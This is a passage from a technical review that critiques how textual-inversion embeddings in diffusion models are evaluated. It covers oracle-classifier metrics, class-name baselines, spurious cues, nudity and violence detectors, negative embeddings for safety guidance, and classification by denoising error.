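Patel and colleagues ran three rating studies on Mechanical Turk, for objects, styles and longer prompts. In each study, three workers rated each of 100 randomly chosen images on a scale of 1 to 5. For objects and styles, the workers judged whether a generated image showed the same concept as three reference images. For longer prompts, they judged how well the image matched its caption.

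CCD correlated with the ratings at −0.99 for objects, −0.95 for styles and −0.73 for longer prompts. A lower CCD is better, so a negative correlation is the desired result. The older scores correlated more weakly, with DINO similarity at 0.28 for objects and 0.66 for styles, and KID at −0.53 for objects and −0.83 for styles.

These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because each uses only four points, the average CCD and average rating of the four learners. For four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. A value at least as far from zero as 0.73 would then occur by chance 27 per cent of the time, and one as far as 0.99 about 1 per cent of the time. The result for objects is therefore probably not due to chance, but the result for longer prompts could easily be. None of the three correlations shows that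 CCD can identify the better of two individual images.

The average ratings also did not always match the CCDs. On styles, raters gave the two versions of textual inversion almost the same score, 4.03 for latent diffusion and 4.08 for Stable Diffusion, although their CCDs were 0.05 and 0.25. Perhaps the style oracle responded to a difference that people did not notice or care about. On objects, all four learners scored between 3.80 and 4.16, so the near-perfect correlation is based on fairly small differences in ratings.

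### Composition

To test whether the embeddings combine with other words, Patel and colleagues took captions from Visual Genome, such as "a dog has a red leash", and replaced the noun with the learned concept, S∗. GPT-3 sorted the captions into relations, actions, attributes and counting. The researchers then restored the ordinary noun and turned each caption into yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was always "yes". ViLT, a model that answers questions about images, answered them. CCD here is ViLT's mean confidence in "yes" on the original photographs minus its mean confidence on the generated images.

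| CCD for the rest of the prompt | Relations | Actions | Attributes | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion, latent diffusion | 0.2074 | 0.2098 | 0.1331 | 0.1231 |
| Textual inversion, Stable Diffusion | 0.1735 | 0.1884 | 0.1091 | 0.1020 |
| DreamBooth | 0.0542 | 0.0496 | 0.0355 | −0.0016 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.0471 | 0.0347 | 0.0163 | −0.0054 |
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 0.0403 | 0.0256 | 0.0184 | −0.0206 |

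The ranking is nearly the reverse of that in the first table. The methods that retrain weights come close to the unmodified model, and textual inversion scores lower than them in every category. On questions about actions, ViLT answered "yes" for 71 per cent of the images from textual inversion on Stable Diffusion, 86 per cent of those from Custom Diffusion and 87 per cent of those from the unmodified model. The unmodified model is the most informative comparison for textual inversion, because only the learned vector differs.

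Other evidence on composition is weaker but supports the same conclusion. *LiteEmbed* (2026), which changes how the optimiser trains the embedding, shows ordinary textual inversion failing on examples such as a custom cat wearing sunglasses. These are selected pictures, so they don't measure how often textual inversion fails.

The two ConceptBed tables probably reflect the same tendency. If the prompt asks for a beagle beside a car and the generator draws only a large beagle, the object oracle assigns "beagle" a high probability and ViLT correctly detects no car. A faithful picture of both would show a smaller dog, but the photographs that set the standard for the object oracle all came from a selection in which the object fills much of the frame. The ViLT questions use the ordinary noun, so any dog with a red leash passes, whatever its breed. Custom Diffusion could therefore do well on composition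 by drawing a generic dog, which would also explain its poor score for objects in longer prompts. Neither table gives the number a user would care about, which is the share of images that show both the right breed and the right leash.

Some of the questions also don't test the category they are assigned to. From "the vine is around clock", Patel and colleagues derived "is there the vine?" and "is there clock?", which leave out the relation. On the counting questions, images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion model passed more often (81 per cent) than the original photographs (78 per cent), probably because ViLT counts badly. The prompts are also unevenly distributed, as eleven breeds of dog account for about 40 per cent of them, with 1,222 for each breed and 19 for each kind of monkey.

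The human ratings only partly support the trade-off. Custom Diffusion scored highest for matching captions, at 4.18, but textual inversion on Stable Diffusion scored 3.69 and DreamBooth 3.56, the reverse of their order in CCD. If the 100 images were split evenly among the learners, each average covers about 25 images, so the difference between 3.69 and 3.56 may be noise. But the claim that textual inversion composes worse than DreamBooth depends on ViLT's answers, and these raters didn't confirm it.

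### The class name as a baseline

Another problem is that ImageNet's object classes already have names. Stable Diffusion can draw a laptop from the word "laptop" without further training, so an embedding that starts at that word already has a low CCD. An embedding that passes the test may therefore have learned the class from the photographs, or it may only have moved to something the model already associated with a word.

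A fair test must include images that the same frozen model generates from the class name. Patel and colleagues included the unmodified model in their composition test but not in their test of whether images show the concept. Two other groups have measured how well class names work as prompts.

Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, generated 100 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the class names as prompts. A classifier that correctly labels 88.2 per cent of real test photographs recognised 84.5 per cent of the generated images. Accuracy varied with how often the class name occurs in LAION-2B, a set of captioned web images like those that Stable Diffusion was trained on. It was 97.1 per cent for the 235 classes whose names occur more than a million times, and 52.2 per cent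 for the 256 classes whose names occur fewer than 10,000 times. For the bird species in the CUB dataset, accuracy was 55.9 per cent on images generated from class names and 93.1 per cent on real photographs.

Schwartz, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report lower figures for the same kind of baseline, 70.5 per cent on ImageNet and 39.7 per cent on CUB. The two groups used different classifiers and prompts, and perhaps different versions of Stable Diffusion. Their figures differ by 14 and 16 points, more than most of the gaps between learners, so an experimenter can't use a class-name figure from another paper.

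For the same reason, little can be concluded from the similarity between textual inversion's accuracy in ConceptBed (84.3 per cent) and that of plain class names in Samuel and colleagues' experiment (84.5 per cent). Samuel and colleagues' classifier had to choose among 1,000 classes, whereas Patel and colleagues' had only 80. Still, the figures make it plausible that class names would have done about as well as the embeddings on common objects, so a low CCD for laptops or ambulances is weak evidence that the vector has learned anything.

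The result for birds is stronger. Names of bird species work badly in both groups' experiments. In Samuel and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 37 points lower for images generated from the names than for real photographs, while the mean confidence for textual inversion's birds was only 0.086 below that for photographs. Differences between the models and between accuracy and confidence probably don't fully explain a gap of this size. The learned vectors very likely contain information about the birds' appearance that the species names do not reliably convey to the model.

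An embedding that outperforms a class name may be making an existing ability more reliable rather than giving the model a new concept. Samuel and colleagues also tested SeedSelect, which keeps the class name and the frozen weights and optimises only the initial noise, so that the generated image resembles a few reference photographs. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 76.1 per cent on the rare ImageNet classes and from 55.9 to 82.8 per cent on birds. Some of the improvement must come from information in the reference photographs, which guide the search for the noise, but the model can evidently draw many of these classes from their ordinary names if it starts from favourable noise.

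### Food on plates and lobsters on plates

An embedding can also score higher than the class name for the wrong reason. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a textual inversion embedding for every ImageNet class, to generate test images that resemble ImageNet's own photographs. For the class "plate", a standard ImageNet classifier, ResNet50, correctly classified about 90 per cent of the images generated from the learned embedding, and about 75 per cent when the prompt added "in the grass". Accuracy was 2 per cent when the prompt used the ordinary word, as in "a photo of a plate in the grass".

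The drop in accuracy seems to come mainly from missing food rather than from the grass. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, whereas Stable Diffusion draws mostly empty plates for the word "plate". When Vendrow and colleagues used the learned embedding to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6 per cent. They also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the results supported this explanation.

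An oracle test on this class would give the embedding an excellent score and the class name a terrible one, although both produce pictures of plates. The embedding has learned the food along with the plate, much as the orange cat's embedding learned the grey sofa, but here the classifier relies on the food too. This is an advantage for Vendrow and colleagues, who wanted images that match ImageNet. As evidence that the embedding has captured the concept of a plate, it is a fault, though a limited one, because adding "empty" to the prompt could remove the food.

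Schwartz and colleagues found similar cues by optimising a vector to raise a classifier's confidence. For "American lobster", the generated image showed a lobster on a plate. For "horizontal bar", most images contained athletes and a gym. The researchers then checked 100 training photographs of each class and found plates and cooked lobsters in 55 per cent of the lobster photographs and an athlete in 95 per cent of the horizontal bar photographs. They warn that each example may be only one of several solutions the optimiser could have reached.

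Classifiers may also rely on texture and other local detail. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), classifiers identified which generator had produced an image, and they were still right 99.43 per cent of the time after the researchers cut the images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and shuffled them. Shuffling destroys the overall shape of any large object, so a classifier can identify generators almost perfectly without that information. Recognising objects is a different task, however, so the result doesn't prove that object classifiers ignore shape.

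An oracle trained on photographs also has to classify generated images, which were absent from its training data. According to *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), most classifiers trained to separate real from generated images can do so with more than 98 per cent accuracy, even where people can't. Part of any CCD may therefore come from traces that the generator leaves in its images whatever the concept. Comparison with the class-name baseline helps account for these traces, because the baseline's images contain them too.

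### Variety within the class

Neither accuracy nor CCD can detect a lack of variety in the generated pictures. A hundred nearly identical pictures of one beagle can have the same CCD as pictures of a hundred different beagles. If each of the nearly identical pictures has a confidence of 0.95 and the mean for real photographs is 0.90, the CCD is −0.05, which is better than that of the real photographs.

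Samuel and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on ImageNet photographs, which, unlike textual inversion, changes the model's weights. Accuracy rose from 84.5 to 86.7 per cent, but a measure of how much of the real images' variety the generated images covered fell from 0.37 to 0.20. They suspected that textual inversion would have a related weakness, because it learns "this specific cat" rather than "this type of cat". So when they adapted it to bird species, they used 30 varied descriptions of each class written by ChatGPT and 80 standard short prompts for both training and generation. They didn't report an oracle accuracy or a diversity score for the resulting embeddings, so the size of the problem for textual inversion is unknown.

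Vendrow and colleagues discarded any image whose CLIP similarity to the class name fell below a threshold that 80 per cent of real ImageNet photographs pass. Of the images generated from plain prompts with the learned embeddings, 92.6 per cent passed. This higher rate hints that the generated images are biased towards typical examples and leave out unusual ones, though CLIP's closeness to Stable Diffusion's own text encoder may explain part of the difference.

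### Training a token against the classifier

Schwartz and colleagues use the classifier to train an embedding instead of to test one. Their method needs no photographs of the class. It adds a new token S_c next to the class name, as in "a photo of a S_c tiger cat", and generates an image, which at first may show a tiger. The program then computes the cross-entropy loss, −log F(c | x), which is large when the classifier gives the intended class c a low probability for the image x. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier and only the final denoising step, because going back through all the steps would take too much memory. The vector for S_c is the only thing updated, and the process repeats with new images generated from the updated vector.

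The same classifier then recognises more of the images, with accuracy rising from 70.5 to 74.5 per cent on ImageNet and from 39.7 to 57.9 per cent on CUB. This is circular as evidence that the images show the right class, because the optimiser searched for exactly the features that raise this classifier's output. A plate under the lobster raises it, and so would any texture that exploits a weakness in the network.

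Schwartz and colleagues tested how much of the gain remains under a classifier that had no part in training the tokens. They took tokens trained against the CUB classifier and scored their images with a second classifier, trained on about 10,000 species from iNaturalist, a separate collection of nature photographs. On the 179 species that the two datasets share, accuracy rose from 28.5 to 32.8 per cent. This is a gain of 4.3 points (15 per cent in relative terms), compared with 18.2 points (46 per cent) when the CUB classifier does the scoring. The second test is harder because the classifier has to choose among some 10,000 species instead of 200, so not all of the lost gain was spurious. Classifiers trained on images generated with the tokens also do better on real photographs than classifiers trained on images generated from class names alone.

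These tokens don't show what textual inversion learns. The class name stays in the prompt and supplies most of the content, so S_c needs to supply only a correction, such as the difference between a tiger and a tiger cat.

Ordinary textual inversion avoids this direct circularity, since the oracle's output never reaches the vector. A weaker form can arise if an experimenter uses the oracle to choose settings. Samuel and colleagues, for instance, used an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to set the balance between SeedSelect's two losses, and also reported that kind of accuracy as their main result. And when the embedding and the oracle are both trained on ImageNet, both can learn to associate plates with food, even though no gradient passes between them. Scoring the images with a classifier trained on a separately collected set of photographs, as Schwartz and colleagues did for the birds, would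 expose such shared associations, unless those photographs contain them too.

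## Detector tests for nudity and violence

An oracle classifier for nudity or violence has no clear standard to meet, unlike one for beagles, where breeders and dog owners would agree about nearly every photograph. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that what people consider safe depends on personal sensitivity, culture and social norms. For example, a bare torso is ordinary on a beach, and viewers disagree about whether a boxing match is violence or sport.

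These concepts also take many visual forms. Lee, Kim and Hwang write in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) that nudity is more abstract than an object or a style because it often arises from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of bare skin. Among the existing safety methods that Na and colleagues compared, DUO worked best on nudity but less well on violence, probably because violent content is so diverse.

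Most studies use automatic detectors to check images for nudity and violence, because few people would want to look through thousands of explicit or bloody pictures. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, generated 4,703 images for a single analysis of nudity. People can also rate such images, and *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports human judgements alongside automatic ones.

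Detectors make mistakes with objects too. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped a detailed numerical comparison for the tench, a freshwater fish, because an ImageNet classifier often labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench. Anyone who knows the fish can spot these mistakes, but people may disagree about whether a nudity detector is wrong to flag a man in swimming shorts.

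### NudeNet, Q16 and multimodal judges

NudeNet detects body parts in an image and returns a box for each one, with a label such as "belly exposed" and a confidence between 0 and 1. To classify the whole image as nude or not, the experimenter has to decide which labels count as nudity and how high the confidence must be.

Q16 labels each image appropriate or inappropriate, without indicating where the problem is. It converts the image into a CLIP vector and compares that with two learned vectors, one for each label. It is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. Researchers use Q16 to score violence, but it covers much more, so an obscene gesture could count as inappropriate with no violence in the picture. Like the CLIP-based similarity scores, Q16 may share some errors with Stable Diffusion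 1.x.

A multimodal model can judge an image by answering a question about it. Na and colleagues scored violence by asking GPT-4o to answer yes or no to whether the content might be "offensive, insulting, threatening" or otherwise cause anxiety. This is question 16 again, and it doesn't mention violence.

Xiang and colleagues asked narrower questions. They used LlavaGuard, an open model for judging the safety of images, and put two questions to it about each picture: whether certain body parts are recognisable, and whether the composition as a whole is nude. For each question q they computed a margin

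m_q = ℓ_q(Yes) − ℓ_q(No)

where ℓ_q is the model's score for an answer. If these scores are logits, as is usual, a margin of 1 means that "yes" is about 2.7 times as probable as "no". The image counts as nude if

m_anatomy ≥ 1.0, and m_composition ≥ 1.640625, and (m_anatomy ≥ 2.5 or s ≥ 0.70)

where s is NudeNet's highest confidence for any of the relevant body parts. NudeNet therefore matters only when LlavaGuard's answer about anatomy is positive but not emphatic. Suppose the two margins are 1.8 and 2.0. With a NudeNet confidence of 0.65 the picture passes, and with 0.72 it counts as nude.

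### One picture under several rules

Papers that use NudeNet alone differ in which labels they count and what threshold they set. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6 and count nine labels, including exposed feet, armpits, belly and male breast. Na and colleagues count only four: female breast, female genitalia, male genitalia and anus. Xiang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.45 when they report NudeNet's results alone and 0.70 in their combined rule.

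In an example with invented confidence scores, NudeNet is run on a picture of a man in swimming shorts on a beach. It correctly labels his chest as an exposed male breast (0.82), and also his belly (0.71) and feet (0.64), but it mistakes a shadow on his chest for an exposed female breast (0.52).

| Labels that count | Threshold | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, including feet and belly | 0.6 | Nude | Three correct detections |
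| Four | 0.45 | Nude | One false detection |
| Four | 0.6 | Not nude | The false detection is below the threshold |

Under the first rule, the detector works correctly and the picture fails because of the list of labels. Under the second, the picture fails because of a detector mistake that a higher threshold would have filtered out. LlavaGuard would presumably output a clear "no" for the anatomy question, so the combined rule would pass the picture regardless of NudeNet's output.

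A short list of labels can also miss nudity. The four labels leave out bare buttocks, which Li and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both include, so a nude figure seen from behind could count as safe in one paper and as a failure in the other two.

The choice of which body parts count as nudity affects how an embedding is judged. If S∗ stands for nudity and feet count, a vector that produces people in sandals gets credit for capturing the concept, and it also gets credit for removing the sandals when used as a negative embedding.

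### Thirty-six cases or none

In October 2026, Xiang and colleagues published a comparison of two rules for detecting nudity. They altered Stable Diffusion 1.4 to stop it from drawing nudity, then tested it on 118 cases. NudeNet, at a threshold of 0.45, flagged 36 of them. The combined rule, which they describe as a test of whether explicit anatomy is recognisable, flagged none.

They also published eight of the pictures that NudeNet had flagged. Causes of false alarms included male torsos, clothed people, armour, puppets, skin-like textures, and blurred patches like those in a censored photograph, which the altered model itself had produced. Whether a blurred body counts as nudity depends on the test's purpose. The blur may not matter for a safety filter, because nothing explicit is visible. In a study of what the model represents, a blur exactly where the nudity would be suggests that the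 model retains some of the concept.

Xiang and colleagues chose the combined rule's thresholds using 83 images with clear labels. On those images, the rule detected 15 of the 19 nude images and raised no false alarms on the other 64. These figures are probably too favourable, because they measured the errors on the same images they used to set the thresholds and left out images without a clear label. With only 19 nude images, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 94 per cent.

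Even so, missed cases can't explain a difference of 36. If the rule detects 79 per cent of nude pictures and its errors are independent, it would miss both of two such pictures only about 4 per cent of the time. Most of NudeNet's 36 detections are therefore very likely false by the stricter definition. The main doubt is whether the detection rate also holds for blurred pictures. The stricter definition also benefits the researchers' own method, though they applied it to every method and hid from the evaluator which model had made each picture.

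The choice of rule changes the results for other models too. For the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ordinary test prompts, NudeNet flagged 94.1 per cent of cases and the combined rule 35.6 per cent. The rule also changed the order of two earlier methods for removing nudity, ESD and UCE. NudeNet flagged 21.2 per cent of cases for ESD and 24.6 per cent for UCE, whereas the combined rule flagged 2.5 per cent for ESD and none for UCE. This reversal is based on only a handful of images, but it shows that the choice of rule can affect how methods rank as well as their percentages.

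### What the agreement between GPT-4o and Q16 means

Na and colleagues checked their violence scores by running Q16 on the same images as GPT-4o. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.943, which the researchers take as support for GPT-4o's reliability.

The correlation is calculated across models and settings, so it doesn't show whether the two judges agree on individual images. Each point represents one configuration and gives the share of its outputs that each judge rated safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both judges flag 80 of 100 images from a weak safety method, 50 from a medium one and 20 from a strong one. Their scores would have a correlation of exactly 1, even if the 50 images that GPT-4o flags for the medium method were the 50 that Q16 passes. Patel and colleagues' correlations between CCD and human ratings have the same limitation.

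Correlation also ignores a constant difference. If Q16 flagged 15 more images than GPT-4o in every configuration, the correlation would still be 1. So the result supports using either judge to rank safety methods that differ a lot, but it doesn't show that either judge flags the right number of images or classifies individual images correctly. And since both judges work from question 16, their agreement is weak evidence that they detect violence in particular.

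Na and colleagues had a more serious problem with nudity, because their method adjusts the encoded prompt during generation to lower NudeNet's score, and NudeNet then scores the finished images. They recognised that this could bias the result, so they repeated the evaluation with a separate classifier from Falconsai. The two classifiers disagreed in places, but the method still did better than the alternatives. Schwartz and colleagues used a second bird classifier for the same purpose, but in their test most of the gain disappeared.

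### A learned vector as a negative embedding

Another way to test a concept embedding is to steer generation away from it and use a detector to check what disappears from the images. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) did this for nudity and violence in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, aiming to make a generator safer.

They started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 models that DUO had already altered to avoid the concept. DUO has a setting, β, that controls how close the altered model stays to the original. A low β makes it safer but changes its pictures more. They then added Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that extends the guidance formula with a term for unwanted content:

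ε̂ = ε_empty + s · (ε_prompt − ε_empty) − μ · (ε_neg − ε_empty)

The last term moves each denoising step away from whatever the negative text describes, with a strength μ that varies with the prompt. Normally the negative text is a list of phrases. Shin and colleagues used 17 phrases for nudity and four for violence, including "bleeding" and "with a gun". In the new version, they replaced the list with a single vector that they had learned by textual inversion.

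Each setting has two scores, safe share and similarity. The safe share is the proportion of images that the detector does not flag. The nudity test uses NudeNet on 95 prompts, and the violence test uses Q16 on 150 prompts. Similarity is one minus the LPIPS distance between each image and the one that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates for the same prompt.

| Safe share / similarity | DUO alone | With written phrases | With the learned vector |
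|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, β = 2000 | 0.4421 / 0.8021 | 0.4842 / 0.7766 | 0.9368 / 0.7119 |
| Nudity, β = 1000 | 0.7158 / 0.7711 | 0.7158 / 0.7443 | 0.9895 / 0.6300 |
| Nudity, β = 500 | 0.9263 / 0.6960 | 0.9368 / 0.6773 | 0.9789 / 0.5596 |
| Violence, β = 2000 | 0.1867 / 0.9167 | 0.5800 / 0.8324 | 0.7600 / 0.7879 |
| Violence, β = 1000 | 0.6133 / 0.8204 | 0.7600 / 0.7836 | 0.8800 / 0.6928 |
| Violence, β = 500 | 0.7533 / 0.6317 | 0.7733 / 0.6388 | 0.8133 / 0.4218 |

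In the first row, the written phrases barely help, while the learned vector raises the number of safe images from 46 to 89 out of 95. A model can retain a concept that was reported as removed. A vector learned from images doesn't depend on the words for the concept, and Shin and colleagues think the altered model has mainly stopped responding to those words.

The improvement is smaller than it appears in the first row, because the learned vector also changes the pictures more. For nudity, written phrases at β = 500 give the same safe share as the learned vector, 0.9368, with a similarity of 0.6773, not far below the learned vector's 0.7119. For violence, written phrases at β = 1000 match the learned vector at β = 2000 almost exactly on both measures. The learned vector's advantage is clearer at the safe end of the range. For violence, it reaches a safe share of 0.88 with a similarity of 0.6928,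 while the written phrases reach at most 0.7733, with a similarity of only 0.6388.

The experiment also tested a fourth value of β and a second method, SAFREE, which changes the parts of a prompt that come close to the unwanted content. This gave 16 comparisons between written phrases and a learned vector. The learned vector had the higher safe share and the lower similarity in all 16.

### Whether the vector removes only the concept

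These results show that the vectors overlap with nudity or violence, since moving away from them removes the content the detectors flag. The vectors could also contain other concepts. Moving away from a vector that stood for people in general would give a perfect safe share for nudity, because a picture without people contains no exposed body parts.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues illustrates the problem, although it changed the text encoder rather than a concept embedding. They trained the encoder's first layer to map prompts about nudity to random directions. The share of test images that counted as nude fell from 24.81 to 0.75 per cent, but the CLIP score between ordinary captions and the images generated from them fell from 0.310 to 0.187. The model had lost much of its ability to follow harmless prompts, which the nudity score does not measure.

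Similarity to the original image is meant to guard against such damage, but it is hard to interpret here because the original often shows nudity, so a successful replacement has to differ from it. In the first row of the table, similarity falls by 0.0647 on average while 43 more images become safe. If those 43 images account for the whole fall, each lost about 0.14 on average, which might be the effect of adding clothes. The fall could equally come from changed faces, poses and backgrounds across all 95 images, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

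A better test would apply the negative embedding to harmless prompts near the boundary of the concept, such as swimmers or marble statues. Li and colleagues did something similar for guns, again with methods that alter the model. They removed "gun" and checked whether the model could still draw cameras, phones and umbrellas. The unmodified model drew a recognisable camera 92.54 per cent of the time. This fell to 39.68 per cent after removal with Co-Erasing, an earlier method that learns from reference images as well as text, but only to 92.06 per cent with their own method. Both methods had a CLIP score of 0.304 on general captions, so that score did not show how much worse Co-Erasing had made the model at drawing cameras.

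Li and colleagues attribute such damage to reference images, which show shapes, poses and surroundings along with the target. Textual inversion has the same weakness, as the orange cat's sofa illustrates. If most of the training pictures for nudity show young women in bedrooms, the vector may encode young women and bedrooms, and the detector would still classify a high share of images as safe.

In both tests, the same detector selected the data and scored the results, which makes its errors harder to detect. For nudity, Shin and colleagues kept only the 77 images that NudeNet had flagged with a confidence of at least 0.75, then used NudeNet to score the results. The vector therefore learned from pictures to which NudeNet responds strongly, and it should lower NudeNet's detections even where NudeNet is wrong. Any form of nudity that NudeNet overlooks would be missing from both the training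 images and the scores. For violence, they used Q16 to select prompts rather than individual images, for both training and evaluation, and then to score the results. The training and evaluation prompts did not overlap, but the test still depended on one detector.

As with the object classifiers, scoring with an unrelated detector would weaken this circularity. Images can also be selected with a classifier other than NudeNet, as Kim and colleagues did when they chose their nudity images with ImageGuard. Better training data would help as well. Kim and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues pair each image with an edited copy that clothes the person and changes the rest of the scene as little as possible. They use these pairs to alter a model, but the pairs could also be used to test whether a vector encodes the nudity or the bedroom, because the two images differ almost only in the nudity.

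### Whether one vector can cover a broad concept

A vector can also be too narrow, for example if it encodes blood rather than violence in general. Shin and colleagues allow several vectors per concept, each learned from its own set of images, but they used only one in their experiments to keep them simple.

One vector did better than 17 phrases for nudity and four for violence. DUO had trained the models to ignore such phrases, so this is weaker evidence of the vector's breadth than it seems. In an unmodified model, the phrases might cover more than the vector does.

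With Safe Latent Diffusion, the learned vector for violence left at least 12 per cent of images flagged at every value of β, whereas the one for nudity never left more than about 6 per cent. This may be because a single vector covers nudity better than violence, but the two tests used different prompts and detectors, and Q16, the violence detector, also flags content that isn't violent. At β = 500, the share of images rated safe in the violence test was 0.8133 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 0.9333 with SAFREE, although the vector was trained the same way. Some of the images that remained flagged were therefore due to the guidance method rather than a gap in what the vector encodes.

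Li and colleagues argue that the embedding of a single word or fixed prompt can't cover everything a concept includes. They replace it with a bank of varied descriptions e_1 … e_N, encoded by the text encoder, and draw a new mixture at each training step:

e = Σ_i w_i e_i, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1

The conditions on the weights keep the mixture between the descriptions, so it can't end up unlike all of them. When they removed guns from a model by training with a single description, 6 per cent of ordinary test prompts still produced a gun, compared with none when they used the full bank. That difference is small, and a gun is a much narrower concept than violence. They also report that mixtures get closer to the target concept's embedding as the bank grows, levelling off at about 30 descriptions. But closeness to a single embedding measures how typical the mixtures are, not how much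 of the concept they cover.

Lee and colleagues derive a direction for nudity from text alone. They take prompts that mention nudity and matching prompts that do not, encode both, and subtract one from the other:

v = E(with the concept) − E(without it)

Lee and colleagues subtract v from the encoded version of a nudity prompt and train the encoder to produce the result instead. What the paired prompts share, such as the person and the room, largely cancels out in v. Textual inversion has no comparable step, so a direction derived from text has the advantage of being more specific to the concept. However, its coverage depends on how the prompts are worded. Lee and colleagues describe nudity as a product of posture, skin and context, and a prompt that mentions nudity outright may not capture every way these cues combine. A vector learned from images can pick up cues that nobody put into words,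 but also cues that don't belong to the concept.

Where in the network a direction comes from also matters. Lee and colleagues compute v from the activations of the text encoder's last layer because they believe the early layers hold general features that many concepts share. The experiment in which captions stopped matching their pictures used first-layer activations, which supports this view. A concept embedding enters the encoder before the first layer, so its effect on the final activations depends on all the encoder's layers. A fair comparison of the two kinds of direction would use the same frozen model, the same varied set of violent and harmless prompts, and a detector that was not used to choose the training data.

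## Recognition tests on real photographs

The tests so far evaluate generated pictures, and the frozen model supplies much of what those pictures show. A recognition test instead checks whether the embedding helps to identify which real photographs show the concept, using photographs that were not part of training. The embedding should help to pick out the orange cat if it encodes what distinguishes that cat from others, but not if it encodes little more than "cat", even if the pictures generated with it look convincing.

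### Classification by denoising error

A diffusion model can classify photographs without any additional network. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, call their version of this method Diffusion Classifier. The program adds random noise to the photograph's latent, as in training, and the UNet predicts that noise once for each candidate prompt. After many such draws, the program chooses the candidate with the lowest average error:

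k̂ = argmin over k of E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v_k))‖²

Textual inversion searches for a vector that minimises the same average error on a fixed set of photographs, whereas the recognition test compares the errors of fixed vectors on a new photograph. Bayes' theorem justifies choosing the class with the lowest error. If all classes are equally likely beforehand, the most probable class is the one under which the photograph is most probable. The logarithm of that probability is hard to compute, but the negative of the average error approximates it, apart from a constant that is the same for every class.

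Suppose there are learned embeddings for three breeds, and the new photograph shows a beagle. With invented errors, three draws might give:

| Draw | Beagle | Foxhound | Basset hound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.315 |
| Medium noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| High noise | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| Average | 0.1570 | 0.1593 | 0.1623 |

The program chooses the beagle, although the first draw alone would have favoured the foxhound. The error differs far less between breeds than between draws, so the program has to test every class with the same noise. If it tested the beagle embedding only at low noise and the foxhound embedding only at high noise, it would choose the foxhound by a wide margin. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with real errors. For a fixed prompt, the error varied greatly from one noise sample to another, while the difference between two prompts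 was much steadier.

Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 with ordinary class names to classify photographs. It classified 87.3 per cent correctly on Oxford Pets, which covers 37 breeds of cat and dog, and 66.3 per cent on a set of 102 kinds of flower. OpenCLIP, the source of Stable Diffusion 2.0's text encoder, reached 94.6 and 79.9 per cent. The results with ordinary names are the baseline for any learned embedding. The method is slow. Classifying one Pets photograph took 18 seconds, and classifying one ImageNet photograph, with 1,000 candidate classes, took about 1,000 seconds.

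Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, describe a recognition test that comes close to directly testing textual inversion. The experimenter adds a few learnable tokens to each class's prompt, trains them on photographs of the class with the denoising loss, and assigns each new photograph to the class whose prompt gives the lowest denoising error. But the tokens supplement a description of the class, so they need not capture the whole concept.

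Wang and Chen trained the noise instead. With two training photographs per class, the trained noise did better on average across eight datasets than the combined results of five random noise samples. A poor result in this test can therefore be due to the noise rather than the embeddings.

### What plain textual inversion achieves

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Class Textual-Inversion Secretly Yields a Semantic-Agnostic Classifier*, tested embeddings on 12 datasets without using class names. They used CLIP instead of the denoising error. For each class, they put the learned vector into "a photo of a S∗" and passed the prompt through CLIP's text encoder. They then compared the results with CLIP's image vector for the new photograph and chose the class with the highest cosine similarity. This method is fast, but it requires the embedding to work with an image encoder that textual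 inversion never used, so the test partly measures transfer to another model.

With 16 training photographs per class, ordinary textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 40.0 per cent accuracy. On ImageNet it reached 35.0 per cent, where guessing would give 0.1. All the embeddings in a dataset started from the same word, such as "pet" for all 37 breeds, so the information that distinguishes the classes must have come from the photographs. But a simpler classifier, which compared each new photograph directly with CLIP's image vectors for the same training photographs, averaged 70.2 per cent. The embeddings evidently lacked much of the useful information in the photographs, or held it in a form that this test could not use. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite image, textual inversion reached only 13.6 per cent, barely better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

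One likely reason is that textual inversion trains each class separately. Two embeddings for similar flowers can both encode "purple petals, green background", and the denoising loss does not penalise the overlap. The method also never trains v to bring CLIP's summary of the prompt close to its summary of the photographs. The same vectors might classify photographs better if each photograph were assigned to the class with the lowest denoising error, which their training minimised.

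### Adding a loss that separates the classes

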